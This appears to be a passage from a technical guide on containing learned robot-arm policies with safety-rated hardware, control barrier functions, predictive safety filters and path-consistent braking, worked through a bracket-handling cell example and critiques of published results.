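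The closest evidence for learned policies comes from Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They used Simplex to supervise a controller trained to imitate demonstrations, as diffusion policies are, and their mobile robot stayed safe even when they introduced faults. The main drawback they identify is that the complex controller may only go where engineers have shown that the simple one can recover, so a cautious estimate of that region rules out some harmless movements. In the bracket cell, underestimating how well the arm brakes would have the same effect.

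Sha lists three conditions for the arrangement to work. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must function correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. Most of the hardware in a containment layer is there to meet these conditions.

### What the safety hardware does

| Part | Function |
|---|---|
| Two-channel safety controller | Evaluates each limit on two separate circuits and stops the arm if either finds a violation or the two disagree |
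| Safe torque off (STO) | Prevents the drive from producing torque |
| Safely limited speed (SLS) | Triggers a stop if the monitored speed exceeds its limit |
| Safely limited position (SLP) | Triggers a stop if a joint is about to leave its permitted range |
| Safety-rated person detection | Reports that someone is present, or how close they are |
| Safe communication | Detects lost, late, repeated or corrupted safety messages |
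| Watchdog timer | Triggers a stop if a computer fails to reset it in time |
| Protected settings | Prevent unauthorised changes to the limits |

The two channels usually follow the Category 3 structure in ISO 13849-1, in which a single fault does not disable the safety function. *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), explains the 2015 edition of the standard with many example circuits.

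The names of the drive functions can mislead. Safe torque off blocks the signals that switch current into the motor, but does not itself slow the arm. Friction, gravity and the mechanical brakes then determine how the arm moves, so many stops use the drives to brake the arm before removing torque. Safely limited speed stops the arm if it exceeds a speed limit, but the robot controller has to keep the arm below that limit.

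Limiting each joint's speed is also an inefficient way to limit the gripper's speed. If the shoulder turns at one radian a second, a gripper 0.3 metres from the axis moves at 0.3 m/s, but one 1.2 metres away moves at 1.2 m/s. Joint limits strict enough for the outstretched arm would make the folded arm needlessly slow. The safety controller therefore has to calculate the gripper's speed from all the joints and the length of the tool. If someone fits a longer gripper and forgets to update that length, the calculated speed will be too low.

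Light curtains and laser scanners are commonly used to detect people, and newer sensors are adding to the options. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* reports that a 3D ultrasonic sensor is rated PL d and safety integrity level (SIL) 2, the rough equivalent in IEC 61508. Sonair, the manufacturer, puts the probability of a dangerous failure below 1.5 in ten million per hour, or less than one failure in about 760 years. That would take up to 15% of what PL d allows for the whole safety function. The sensor, controller and drives must all work for the arm to stop, so their failure rates add up.

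Safe communication lets safety messages travel over an ordinary network cable. The sender adds a sequence number, its identity and a checksum to each message, and the receiver stops the arm if a message is missing or faulty. The safety controller should therefore send permission to move continuously, instead of sending a command only when the arm must stop, so that a cut cable also stops the arm.

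A watchdog is a timer that a computer has to reset at short intervals. If the computer freezes, the timer runs out and triggers a stop. A watchdog on the policy computer detects a crash but not a dangerous movement, because the computer can keep resetting the timer while the policy swings the gripper at someone's head. The safety controller needs its own watchdog, on hardware that a fault in the controller cannot disable.

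The last row of the table matters more with a learned policy, because the policy computer often has a network connection and receives regular updates. Nesti and colleagues describe the usual neural-network software as large, dependent on outside libraries and exposed to cyberattack. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) write in *S3A* that Stuxnet, malicious software that reached industrial control systems, ended the belief that factory equipment was out of attackers' reach. In the bracket cell, the policy computer may read the current speed limit to plan around it, but its connection should not let it change the limit. Changing a limit should require a password or physical key, and the safety controller should check at start-up that its settings match the approved set.

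### Why a mathematical proof is not a safety rating

Many researchers propose a safety filter, software that checks each movement from the policy and passes, changes or replaces it to keep the arm within stated limits. Some filters come with a proof that the arm will never cross a limit. Such a proof applies only if the model of the arm is accurate, the measurements are correct within stated errors, and the program runs on time.

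A safety rating covers how those conditions can fail in a physical machine. A memory cell may flip, a sensor may freeze at its last value, or the operating system may pause the filter to install an update. To claim PL d, engineers estimate how often the components fail dangerously, how many of those failures the diagnostics catch, and whether one event could disable both channels. They also have to follow a controlled process for writing and testing the software.

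A filter on an ordinary computer can therefore have a correct proof and still lack a safety rating. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) observe in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that even formally verified protection in an application leaves the system exposed to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the processor. They move the trusted part into a combination of dedicated hardware and software. Sha similarly suggests putting the trusted controller on a programmable logic chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

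Some software layers have neither a proof nor a rating. *PIER* (2026) presents a set of checks on what a robot perceives before it acts. It warns against equating these checks with runtime-assurance guarantees, because PIER has no verified backup controller and proves nothing about the robot's dynamics. Descriptions of other products with a "safety layer" do not always make such limits clear.

A rating also doesn't guarantee that the separation distance was calculated correctly. If the distance is miscalculated as 0.48 metres instead of 1.48, a PL d controller will reliably enforce 0.48 metres.

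Engineers commonly use two layers. A filter on the policy side, which is not safety-rated, prevents unnecessary stops, and a safety-rated guard enforces the outer limit. Suppose that in the bracket cell the policy commands too high a speed 20 times an hour, and each protective stop lasts 30 seconds. With the guard alone, the cell loses ten minutes of every hour. A filter that slows the arm before it reaches the guard's limit can avoid most of those stops.

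The filter's limits must be stricter than the guard's. If the guard requires 1.48 metres at 1 m/s, the filter might aim for 1.6, because with equal limits a small measurement error could trip the guard while the filter was working properly. The risk assessment gives the filter no credit, so the guard must be sufficient even if the filter fails completely. This rule can be hard to maintain, because after a year in which the filter has prevented nearly every stop, a production manager may see the guard's limit as wasted space and ask to loosen it. But the filter's record covers only the situations that have occurred so far, and a new policy or product may bring different ones.

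### Faults that disable both channels

Two channels help most when they fail independently. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of action. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are out at once is one in a million. If 2% of failures are *common-cause failures*, which hit both channels together, that chance rises to about one in 50,000, roughly 20 times as high.

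If both channels share a power supply, for example, an overvoltage may make both fail at once. A shared clock that runs slow makes both watchdogs trip late. If both channels read one angle sensor and it slips on its shaft, they will receive the same false position, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Both channels will also have the same bugs if they run identical software, and both will heat up if they share a cabinet that gets hot.

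ISO 13849-1 uses a points table to score measures against common cause failure. In the version reproduced in Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, physical separation of the signal paths and protection against excess voltage, pressure or current earn 15 points each, and the use of different technologies or designs earns 20. A design needs 65 points out of 100, so two identical channels can still pass.

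That test may be reasonable for relays, which mostly wear out at different times, but it is a poor one for learned components. Two copies of a neural network with the same training will overlook the same worker in the same unusual posture, even if they run on separate computers with separate power supplies. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or sensor types. In the bracket cell, a laser scanner beside the camera would add more protection than a second camera with the same software.

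### Separate hardware or a shared computer

The cleanest design puts the safety controller in its own box with its own power supply. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) argue for separation using the example of nuclear power, where Canadian rules require safety systems to be completely separate from control systems. At the Darlington plant, the safety software had tens of thousands of lines and the control software had hundreds of thousands. They argue that a small separate system is far easier to verify than a combined one because verification effort can grow exponentially with size. They also report pressure to relax the rule, which they say came from manufacturers rather than regulators.

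Manufacturers have a reason to put the safety controller and the policy on one computer. Nesti and colleagues consider separate computers unsuitable for some autonomous machines with tight limits on size, weight and power. They ran both parts on one chip under a *hypervisor*, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. Linux and the neural network ran in one virtual machine, and the monitor and trusted controller ran in the other. The design worked on the pendulum and the rover, but the two parts still shared a chip, and the designers had to measure and allow for the delay between them. A humanoid may need that compromise, but the bracket cell has room for a cabinet to hold a separate safety controller.

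NVIDIA now sells a commercial version of the shared approach, Halos for Robotics, which it announced in June with its IGX Thor computer as the hardware (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA says the chip contains a "safety island" with its own inputs, outputs, power and clocks, physically isolated from the main processors, and that a hypervisor can separate Linux from a real-time system for safety-critical work. Developers can get the software through an early-access programme. NVIDIA also describes the island as "SIL 3 capable", which means that engineers could use it in a safety function up to that level. The whole function, from the sensor to the drives, still needs its own assessment.

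NVIDIA's design for autonomous forklifts shows why the whole safety chain matters. These forklifts often stop inside trailers because their sensors register the walls as obstacles. The design uses cameras in the building to monitor the loading area, and temporarily mutes the forklift's own protection when an AI model detects nobody there. The decision logic runs on the safety island, but it relies on detections from a learned model on the main processors. If the model misses a worker, even a perfectly functioning island will switch off the protection. NVIDIA adds a monitor that restores the protection when a camera is blocked or the images look unfamiliar, and reports that the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. The monitor does not cover the case where the image looks normal but the model is wrong. The bracket cell should be stricter, allowing AI detection to slow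 or stop the arm but never to mute the rated scanner.

NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers have integrated its products, before an outside body certifies the finished system. *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026), a trade-press article, describes the commercial ambition in its title. A buyer should ask for the outside body's certificate and check which safety function it covers.

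*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper design with two identical low-cost computers. Each independently processes camera images to find people in a danger zone. Each also has its own power supply and watchdog, and checks the other's voltage and regular "heartbeat" signal. The time from image to safety signal, excluding the time the arm takes to brake, averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds across three scenarios, with a maximum of 58.

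The group then introduced faults:

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2.01 s | 1.2 s |

The two-second figure is meant to avoid false alarms, but a person can walk 3.2 metres in that time. The other computer is supposed to provide protection in the meantime, as it does during the 40 seconds of a restart. During that time, the cell has only one working channel. An independent second fault is unlikely in so short a period, but whatever disabled the first computer may also disable the second, identical one.

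Huang and colleagues call the 58 milliseconds a worst case, but it is only the longest time they measured in 10,000 cycles, or about six minutes of operation if the cycles ran consecutively. PL d concerns failures that may happen less than once in a million hours. They also did not publish how often the detector misses a person, which matters at least as much as its speed.

The distance rule from Huang and colleagues has a more serious gap. They derived it with help from a language model that interpreted ISO 13849-1, a standard on the reliability of control systems rather than on distances. The rule multiplies the closing speed by the signal delay and adds 1.5 times the arm's braking distance. For a bracket arm limited to 1 m/s, that gives about 0.45 metres, but the worker walks 0.64 metres while the arm is braking. Huang and colleagues claim a practical path towards PL d, not certification,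 and the fault tests support the hardware part of that claim.

The Mantis MR-1 arm is a better example of a finished product. According to Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), a February press release, the testing company SGS Fimko certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The company claims 47 safety functions, all at PL d, a top speed of 10 m/s and the first such certification for a fast industrial arm without a fence. Sensors in the arm detect approaching objects, and the arm adjusts its speed. In June, Mantis Robotics (2026) described the system as a reflex that needs no external sensors. If the claims are accurate, a builder can buy the arm and much of its containment layer as one certified unit.

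The company attributes the arm's abilities to "Physical AI" but does not define the term or say whether a generative policy has ever controlled the arm. It also omits the detection range and the stopping distance, which a builder needs for the separation formula. Stopping from 10 m/s within its 0.9-metre reach would require about 22 times the deceleration used in the formula for the bracket arm, so the arm presumably slows down well before anyone comes close. The certificate covers only the robot, so the builder would still have to assess the rest of the cell.

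## Choosing a filter that corrects unsafe commands

When the policy commands a movement that would break a limit, the filter on the policy side can replace that command with the nearest one that respects the limit. The robot then keeps moving and often finishes its task, but it may take a path that neither the policy nor an engineer chose.

### Safe sets and the barrier condition

Engineers first write the limit as a function $h(x)$ of the arm's state $x$, which includes its position and speed. The *safe set* contains every state where $h(x) \ge 0$. For the front edge of the table in the bracket cell, $h$ could be the distance the gripper has left before it reaches the edge.

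Being inside a limit now is not enough. An arm that is 10 cm from the edge and moving towards it at 1 m/s has not crossed it yet, but with braking of 2.5 m/s² it needs 20 cm to stop. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, therefore define safety through sets that the system can always stay in once it is there. A *control barrier function* is a function $h$ that describes such a set. In every state of the set, at least one available command must satisfy the barrier condition, which in its simplest form is:

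$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Here $x_k$ is the state now, $x_{k+1}$ is the state one control cycle later, and $\gamma$ is the largest share of the remaining margin that the arm may use up in one cycle. If $h$ starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. In each cycle, the filter looks for the command $u$ that meets this condition and differs least from the policy's command $u_{\text{policy}}$:

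$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

Suppose the gripper moves straight towards the edge, the filter runs ten times a second and $\gamma$ is 0.2. With $d$ metres left and a speed of $u$, the gripper will have $d - 0.1u$ metres left after one cycle. The condition requires this to be at least $0.8d$, so $u$ may not exceed $2d$. The policy keeps commanding 1 m/s:

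| Distance left | Highest permitted speed | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m | 1.60 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.80 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| 0.32 m | 0.64 m/s | 0.64 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

Once the gripper is half a metre from the edge, it covers a fifth of the remaining distance in each cycle, so it never reaches the edge. If the policy also commands a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, the filter does not change it, and the gripper moves along the edge instead of stopping in front of it.

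The arm's braking ability limits the choice of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the permitted speed is $5d$, so the gripper may move at 1 m/s when it is 20 cm from the edge. One cycle later it is 10 cm away and the limit is 0.5 m/s. Slowing to that speed in a tenth of a second takes 5 m/s² of braking, twice what the arm can do, so the gripper overshoots the edge by at least 10 cm. Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier function for this setting. A better choice subtracts the braking distance, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is the arm's speed towards the edge and $a$ is its braking rate.

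Finding a valid function for a whole arm is harder. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates the largest safe set by working backwards from the states that violate a limit, but it does so on a grid. A six-joint arm has six angles and six speeds, so even ten grid points for each would give a trillion states. Engineers usually build a barrier function by hand instead. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, a hand-built function generally covers only part of the true safe set, so the filter also blocks some harmless movements.

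### Checking that a stopping plan exists

Before a *predictive safety filter* passes a command on, it looks for a complete plan that starts with this command, respects every limit and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. It therefore doesn't need a large ready-made safe set. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes this search as computing a backup plan on the fly. For an arm bolted to the floor, the final state can be a standstill behind the edge of the table. If the filter finds a plan, it passes the policy's command unchanged. If not, it searches for the closest command that has one.

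In the bracket cell, the arm again approaches the edge at 1 m/s. With 30 cm left, the predictive filter lets it continue for another tenth of a second, which leaves exactly the 20 cm it needs to stop. After that, full braking is the only command with a valid plan. The barrier filter with $\gamma = 0.2$ began to slow the arm at 50 cm, so the predictive filter intervenes later but more sharply. A real design would add a margin, since this plan leaves no room for error.

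If the computer cannot find a new plan in the next cycle, the arm can follow the rest of the old one, as *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proposes. Schoellig and colleagues also describe *model predictive shielding*, in which the computer simulates one fixed backup, such as braking at the full rate, instead of searching for the best plan. It switches to the backup if the policy's next command would make the backup unsafe.

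This planning takes more computing than a single barrier condition. With a linear model and simple limits, the search is a *quadratic program*, which solvers handle quickly and reliably. A jointed arm is nonlinear, so the problem can have several local solutions or take too long to solve. Shielding is more attractive for the bracket cell because a stop is already a good backup and simulating it takes a predictable time.

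### A barrier function for the distance to a person

Parma and colleagues, whose constants the bracket cell borrows, built a barrier function for speed and separation monitoring. Their function predicts the smallest distance between a person and the arm during an emergency stop and subtracts the margin $C$ of 0.25 metres:

$$h = d_{\min} - C$$

The prediction starts from the person's measured speed and acceleration and assumes that the acceleration stays constant. It models the arm's stop as the separation formula does. The person and the arm can be closest at the start, at the end of the reaction time, when the arm has stopped, or when both move at the same speed. The program works out which moment applies and calculates the distance directly, so it can repeat the prediction 500 times a second.

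This function was tested in two controllers. Method I follows a desired movement as closely as the barrier allows but does not constrain the robot to its path. Method II can also slow the robot's progress along the path, and it limits how far each joint may deviate from it. The baseline is a standard SSM module that keeps the robot exactly on the path and slows or stops it according to the conventional formula.

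In simulation, all three controlled a UR10e arm on the same pick-and-place route for 15,000 seconds while the program replayed recorded human movements:

| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed laps | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Mean speed as a share of the planned speed | 0.15 | Not applicable | 0.81 |
| Mean path error | None by design | 0.0384 m | 0.0143 m |

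Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints. For a robot that moves parts, a missed waypoint may mean a missed part. Multiplying the laps by the share of waypoints reached gives about 625 for Method I, 733 for Method II and 41 for the baseline, so Method II probably did the most useful work. Method I also swerved into the operator's workspace.

The headline 63% reduction in path error for Method II comes from the simulation. On the real arm, its mean error was 0.0113 metres against 0.0232 for the comparison, a reduction of about 51%. The spread of these errors is unclear, because the text gives standard deviations of 0.0081 and 0.0287 metres and the chart gives 0.0341 and 0.0387. The published limit on joint deviation is 4.43 radians (about 254 degrees) for the first two joints and more for the others, which would hardly restrict the arm. The figure may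 be a misprint, or the controller may stay near its path mainly because the optimisation penalises deviations.

Most of the gain over the baseline appears to come from using the worker's measured speed. The conventional formula assumes the worker is always walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. If the worker stands still one metre away, it limits the arm to just under 0.6 m/s in the bracket cell. A barrier that uses the worker's measured speed of zero lets the arm move at about 1.6 m/s. But at that speed, the arm needs 0.79 seconds to react and stop, and will then be only 25 cm from where the worker stood. A worker can easily reach forward 25 cm in that time.

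This weakness appeared in the real-robot test, where $h$ at times fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that the person's movement changed faster than the controller had estimated and that the arm could not reverse instantly. They suggest a larger $C$, which would reduce the gain in speed.

A builder would also struggle to use this gain behind a conventional safety-rated guard. The guard in the bracket cell would stop the arm at 0.6 m/s, so a filter that allowed 1.6 m/s would cause constant protective stops. To allow the higher speed, the guard itself would have to measure the person's movement with a safety-rated sensor. Parma and colleagues note that certified sensors for tracking people in real time have begun to reach the market, but their own tracking used a stereo camera, with a radar-camera sensor to cross-check position.

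### When no safe command exists

A barrier filter's proof holds only if the filter finds a command that satisfies all its constraints in every cycle. Sometimes no such command exists. If the worker approaches the gripper at 1.6 m/s and the barrier allows the gap to close at only 0.6 m/s, the gripper must retreat at at least 1 m/s. But if the gripper is 20 cm from the back wall, a second barrier with the rule from the first example limits the retreat to 0.4 m/s. No command satisfies both barriers, even though each is reasonable by itself.

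When the constraints conflict, the filter's safety proof no longer applies in that cycle, and the fallback determines whether the worker gets hurt. Conflicts are most likely when someone moves fast or the arm has little room, which is also when the worker most needs protection. The fallback therefore needs its own safety argument, even if the filter has a perfect record in ordinary cycles.

In Parma and colleagues' Method II, the controller brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow and halts its progress along the path. If the arm has left its permitted corridor, the controller widens the corridor to include the arm, then lets it narrow again as the arm returns. This is a sensible fallback, but it cannot guarantee separation because a person may already be too close for the arm to stop in time.

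As another fallback, their controller repeats its previous command when the solver takes longer than the two-millisecond cycle. This happened in 0.0004% of cycles, which at 500 cycles a second is about seven repeats an hour. One repeat hardly matters, since an acceleration of 2.5 m/s² changes the speed by only 5 millimetres a second in two milliseconds. But if the solver froze, the same rule would keep its last command active indefinitely. The builder should limit consecutive repeats, perhaps to two or three, and then trigger a stop outside the filter.

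Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, address the same problem for predictive filters, which can fail after even small deviations from the model. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because it penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them. That solution steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This is valuable for a drone, which cannot switch off in the air. For the bracket arm, a recovery movement near a person seems harder to justify than a stop, because the arm would be moving while already outside its limits.

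### A plug-in filter for vision-language-action models

A barrier function needs the position and shape of each obstacle, but a VLA model works directly from camera images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called AEGIS that gets the positions and shapes from separate models and works with an existing VLA without retraining it.

AEGIS first gives an image and the task instruction to a vision-language model, which identifies the most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton. An object detector then finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points. AEGIS encloses this cloud in an ellipsoid, an egg-like shape, and the gripper in another. The barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, not counting the time needed to find the obstacle.

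To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 32 scenarios, each run for 50 episodes. It places everyday objects near the target or in the robot's way. The unfiltered policy $\pi_{0.5}$, a flow-matching VLA, avoided all collisions in 18.7% of episodes, and AEGIS raised this to 77.9%. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1%, because the robot knocked over objects that then blocked its target less often. These figures are for policies that could move the gripper but not rotate it. With rotation allowed, AEGIS avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes.

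Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, yet collisions happened in more than a fifth of the episodes. The proof assumes that AEGIS has chosen the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced the obstacle, or the program discarded too many points and made the ellipsoid too small. The barrier also protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something.

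The AEGIS paper also covers tests on a real arm, but it presents the results as video comparisons rather than success rates. None of this evidence concerns people, and the paper lists fast-moving obstacles as future work. In the bracket cell, AEGIS might choose the bin as the most critical obstacle and ignore the worker's hand. AEGIS could reduce damage to trays and tools, but it would be a poor way to keep the arm away from a person.

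Even a correct intervention can lead the policy into the unfamiliar states that Römer and colleagues warn about. They report that a filter that only brakes along the intended path improves task success by up to 68% over reactive filters such as control barrier functions.

### Constraints inside the sampling process

A filter like AEGIS corrects one finished action at a time. With a diffusion or flow-matching policy, a programmer can instead apply the constraints while the model is still turning noise into an action chunk. The model can then use the remaining steps to adapt the rest of the movement to the correction.

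English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, did this with $\pi_{0.5}$. After each of the ten sampling steps, their program adds up the ten actions in the half-formed chunk to predict the gripper's path. If any point on it violates the barrier condition, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the chunk that fixes it. Each correction takes less than a millisecond, so even a correction at every step adds less than ten milliseconds per chunk. On SafeLIBERO, without gripper rotation, they report:

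| | No filter | AEGIS | Constraints during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Completed tasks | 50.9% | 68.1% | 81.6% |
| Average episode length | 278 steps | 262 steps | 300 steps |

The largest improvement was on long tasks, where the completion rate rose from 43.8% with AEGIS to 76.8%. But the comparison favours the new method, which received exact obstacle positions from the simulator while AEGIS had to find the obstacles in images. Even with exact positions, the robot hit something in about one episode in six. English and colleagues protect only the gripper, as AEGIS does, and their simplified shapes can underestimate the clearance the gripper needs. On one task, their method avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS.

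Enforcing constraints during sampling can also trap a half-formed path. *SafeDiffuser* (2023), which solves a quadratic program at every sampling step, explains that once a point satisfies the constraint, it may not cross an obstacle to reach the better route on the other side. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) avoids this by letting the model complete the path before correcting it. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) keeps the barriers in the sampling process but adds a predictive controller that refines the path after every step. The paper reports better safety and task success than earlier methods in four simulated scenarios, three of them with moving obstacles, and includes a test on a real Franka arm.

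The starting noise is another problem, because a random chunk almost certainly violates the limits. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) starts with limits loose enough to include the noise and tightens them until the real limits apply at the last step. Most of the correction then happens early, before the details of the sample are set. The paper proves that the final sample satisfies the limits if every step meets the exact barrier condition. For speed, however, the program uses a linear approximation of that condition, and the paper gives no bound on how far the resulting errors can add up. The researchers observed no violations in their experiments, which included the Push-T policy.

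Their computing overhead is hard to apply to a robot. They measured about 33 milliseconds, or 13%, on image generation. This figure is per image in the text but per sampling step in the table's caption, so at 200 steps per image the total could be 33 milliseconds or 6.6 seconds. An action chunk contains far fewer numbers than an image and should take much less time, but a builder would have to measure the overhead on the computer that runs the policy.

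Even an exact guarantee would cover only the chunk of actions. The arm's controller must still convert the chunk into joint movements, and the elbow may cross a limit even if every sampled gripper position stays within it. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) assumes that the system's inputs are unlimited, which for an arm would mean unlimited braking. People also move after the check. SafeLIBERO runs at 20 actions a second, so a ten-action chunk lasts half a second, during which a person can walk 80 cm. A filter that checks each action against the latest measurement reacts sooner than one that checks the whole chunk in advance.

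Like any filter on the policy computer, these constraints can only reduce how often the safety-rated guard has to step in, but they may cover hazards that speed and position limits miss. In *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gu, Cheng and Gao (2026) turn rules such as not moving liquids above electronics into barriers around objects. A language model identifies which rules apply, so a rule it misses gets no barrier.

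### What every filter has to assume

All of these filters predict what the arm will do next. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how accurately the arm's state is measured, how closely the arm follows commands, and how well the load in the model matches the real one.

A filter may allow an unsafe command if its estimate of the state is wrong, even when its calculation is correct. If the camera's measurements are a tenth of a second old, a walking worker is up to 16 cm closer than the filter calculates. If this error has a known maximum, the designer can subtract that maximum from $h$, but this margin doesn't help if the camera misses the worker altogether. The worker and the robot also move between checks. At a combined speed of 2.6 m/s, the gap between them closes by about half a centimetre from one check to the next if the filter runs 500 times a second, and by 13 cm if it runs 20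 times a second. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that finding enough clearance at each check does not prove that there was enough in between.

*Tracking error* is the difference between the commanded and the actual movement. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a badly calibrated drive always adds 5 cm/s towards the edge. When the gripper reaches the edge, the filter commands it to stop, but it keeps drifting. It settles 2.5 cm past the edge, where the filter's command to move back cancels the drift. A margin of 2.5 cm would keep the gripper from passing the edge. If the error has no upper bound, for example because a joint is slipping, no margin is enough, and the safety controller has to detect the fault from its own position measurements.

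A heavier payload makes the arm brake more slowly. If the motors can slow a moving mass of 7.5 kg at 2.5 m/s², an unexpected 3 kg object reduces the deceleration to about 1.8 m/s². From 1 m/s, the arm then travels 28 cm before stopping instead of 20 cm, and the worker has an extra 0.16 seconds to approach. Together, the arm and the worker close the distance between them by 34 cm more than the filter planned for, which exceeds the 25 cm margin.

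Several smaller errors can occur at once. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives an example in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, braking falls to 1.2 m/s² and the position uncertainty rises by 10 cm. The required separation increases from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A filter that still used the original values would accept a distance of 2 metres, which is 0.86 metres too short. In the bracket cell, the arm should therefore weigh each load while it is still moving slowly over the bin, and stop if the gripper holds more than one bracket.

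## Choosing a filter that slows or stops the robot on its intended path

People usually record demonstrations for a policy with no safety filter running. If a filter later pushes the arm sideways, away from a worker's hand, the gripper may end up at a height or angle that never occurs in the recordings. The policy then has to sample its next chunk from a camera view it has not learned to interpret. If that chunk is poor, the arm drifts further from what was recorded, and the next chunk will probably be worse. Römer and colleagues argue that filters that correct the path, such as barrier functions, often cause these *out-of-distribution* situations.

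A filter that uses *path-consistent braking* changes only the arm's speed. This largely avoids the problem, because the arm still passes through the positions the policy chose, just later. The conventional module that Parma and colleagues used as their baseline already slows an arm this way along a fixed route. But a policy has no fixed route and replaces its chunk several times a second, so the filter first has to turn each chunk into a path on which the arm can brake.

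### From an action chunk to a path with a stop at the end

Römer and colleagues built such a filter and named it PACS. In the version they describe, each action in a chunk is a change in the joint angles, $\Delta\hat q_i$. The program starts from the arm's current joint angles $\hat q_0$ and adds the changes one by one:

$$\hat q_{i+1} = \hat q_i + \Delta \hat q_i$$

The intended path is a series of waypoints. On a real arm, the diffusion policy produced 16 actions at a time, and the robot executed six before the policy sampled again. At 33 milliseconds per action, each path of six actions lasted about 0.2 seconds.

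The program then calculates the fastest movement through all the waypoints that keeps within the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). This takes about five milliseconds. Earlier filters of this type accepted only one goal position, and the arm had to stop there. Given a chunk, they would have had to stop the arm at every waypoint or skip some of them.

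A faster loop now takes over and runs up to 1,000 times a second. In each cycle, it reads the latest measurement of the person's position and builds a trial movement from a short piece of the intended path and a complete stop further along it. If the whole trial movement is safe, the arm executes the short piece and the program stores the stop. If not, the arm begins the stop stored at the last successful check. Once the person moves away, a new check succeeds and the arm speeds up again on the same path. One check took 0.20 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.64 for the barrier filter in the same experiments.

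The policy must also work when the filter slows the robot. Römer and colleagues give the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds, because it would otherwise receive unfamiliar input whenever the arm moved at a tenth of its usual speed. The input can still be unfamiliar because the images also show the worker, and a sleeve across the tray may cause the policy to make errors even if the arm has never left its path.

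### What the person could reach in the meantime

The safety check uses *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state a system could get into, given where it may be now and what it is able to do. For a person, the simplest version needs only a measured position, an upper limit $\delta$ on the measurement error, the sensor delay $t_d$ and a maximum speed $v_{\max}$. After $t$ seconds, each point on the body must lie within this distance of where the sensor saw it:

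$$r(t) = \delta + v_{\max}\,(t + t_d)$$

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) encloses these regions in capsules, cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap. It also encloses the moving arm in capsules. The arm's capsules fit much more tightly because its path is known and they have to allow only for how far it may stray from that path. Under speed and separation monitoring, a movement passes if no human capsule overlaps a robot capsule before the arm has stopped. Under power and force limiting, the capsules may overlap if the arm's energy is below the limit for the part of the body in the human capsule.

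Unlike the separation formula, this check accounts for the arm's direction. If the bracket arm moves parallel to the front edge of the table at 1 m/s, the worker can cover 0.88 metres while the arm reacts and stops, and the margin adds 0.25 metres. A distance of 1.13 metres is therefore enough, whereas the formula requires 1.48 metres because it assumes that the arm is heading straight for the worker. As with Parma's barrier function, the filter could use the shorter distance only if the safety-rated guard also accounted for the arm's direction.

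When a filter brakes the robot, it has to predict where objects will be until the robot has stopped. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) compared two filters that check a braking manoeuvre, in scenes where a physical event changed how an object moved. The filter that used the objects' current positions kept 43.3% of episodes free of collisions, and the one that used their predicted positions kept 99.3% (149 of 150) free.

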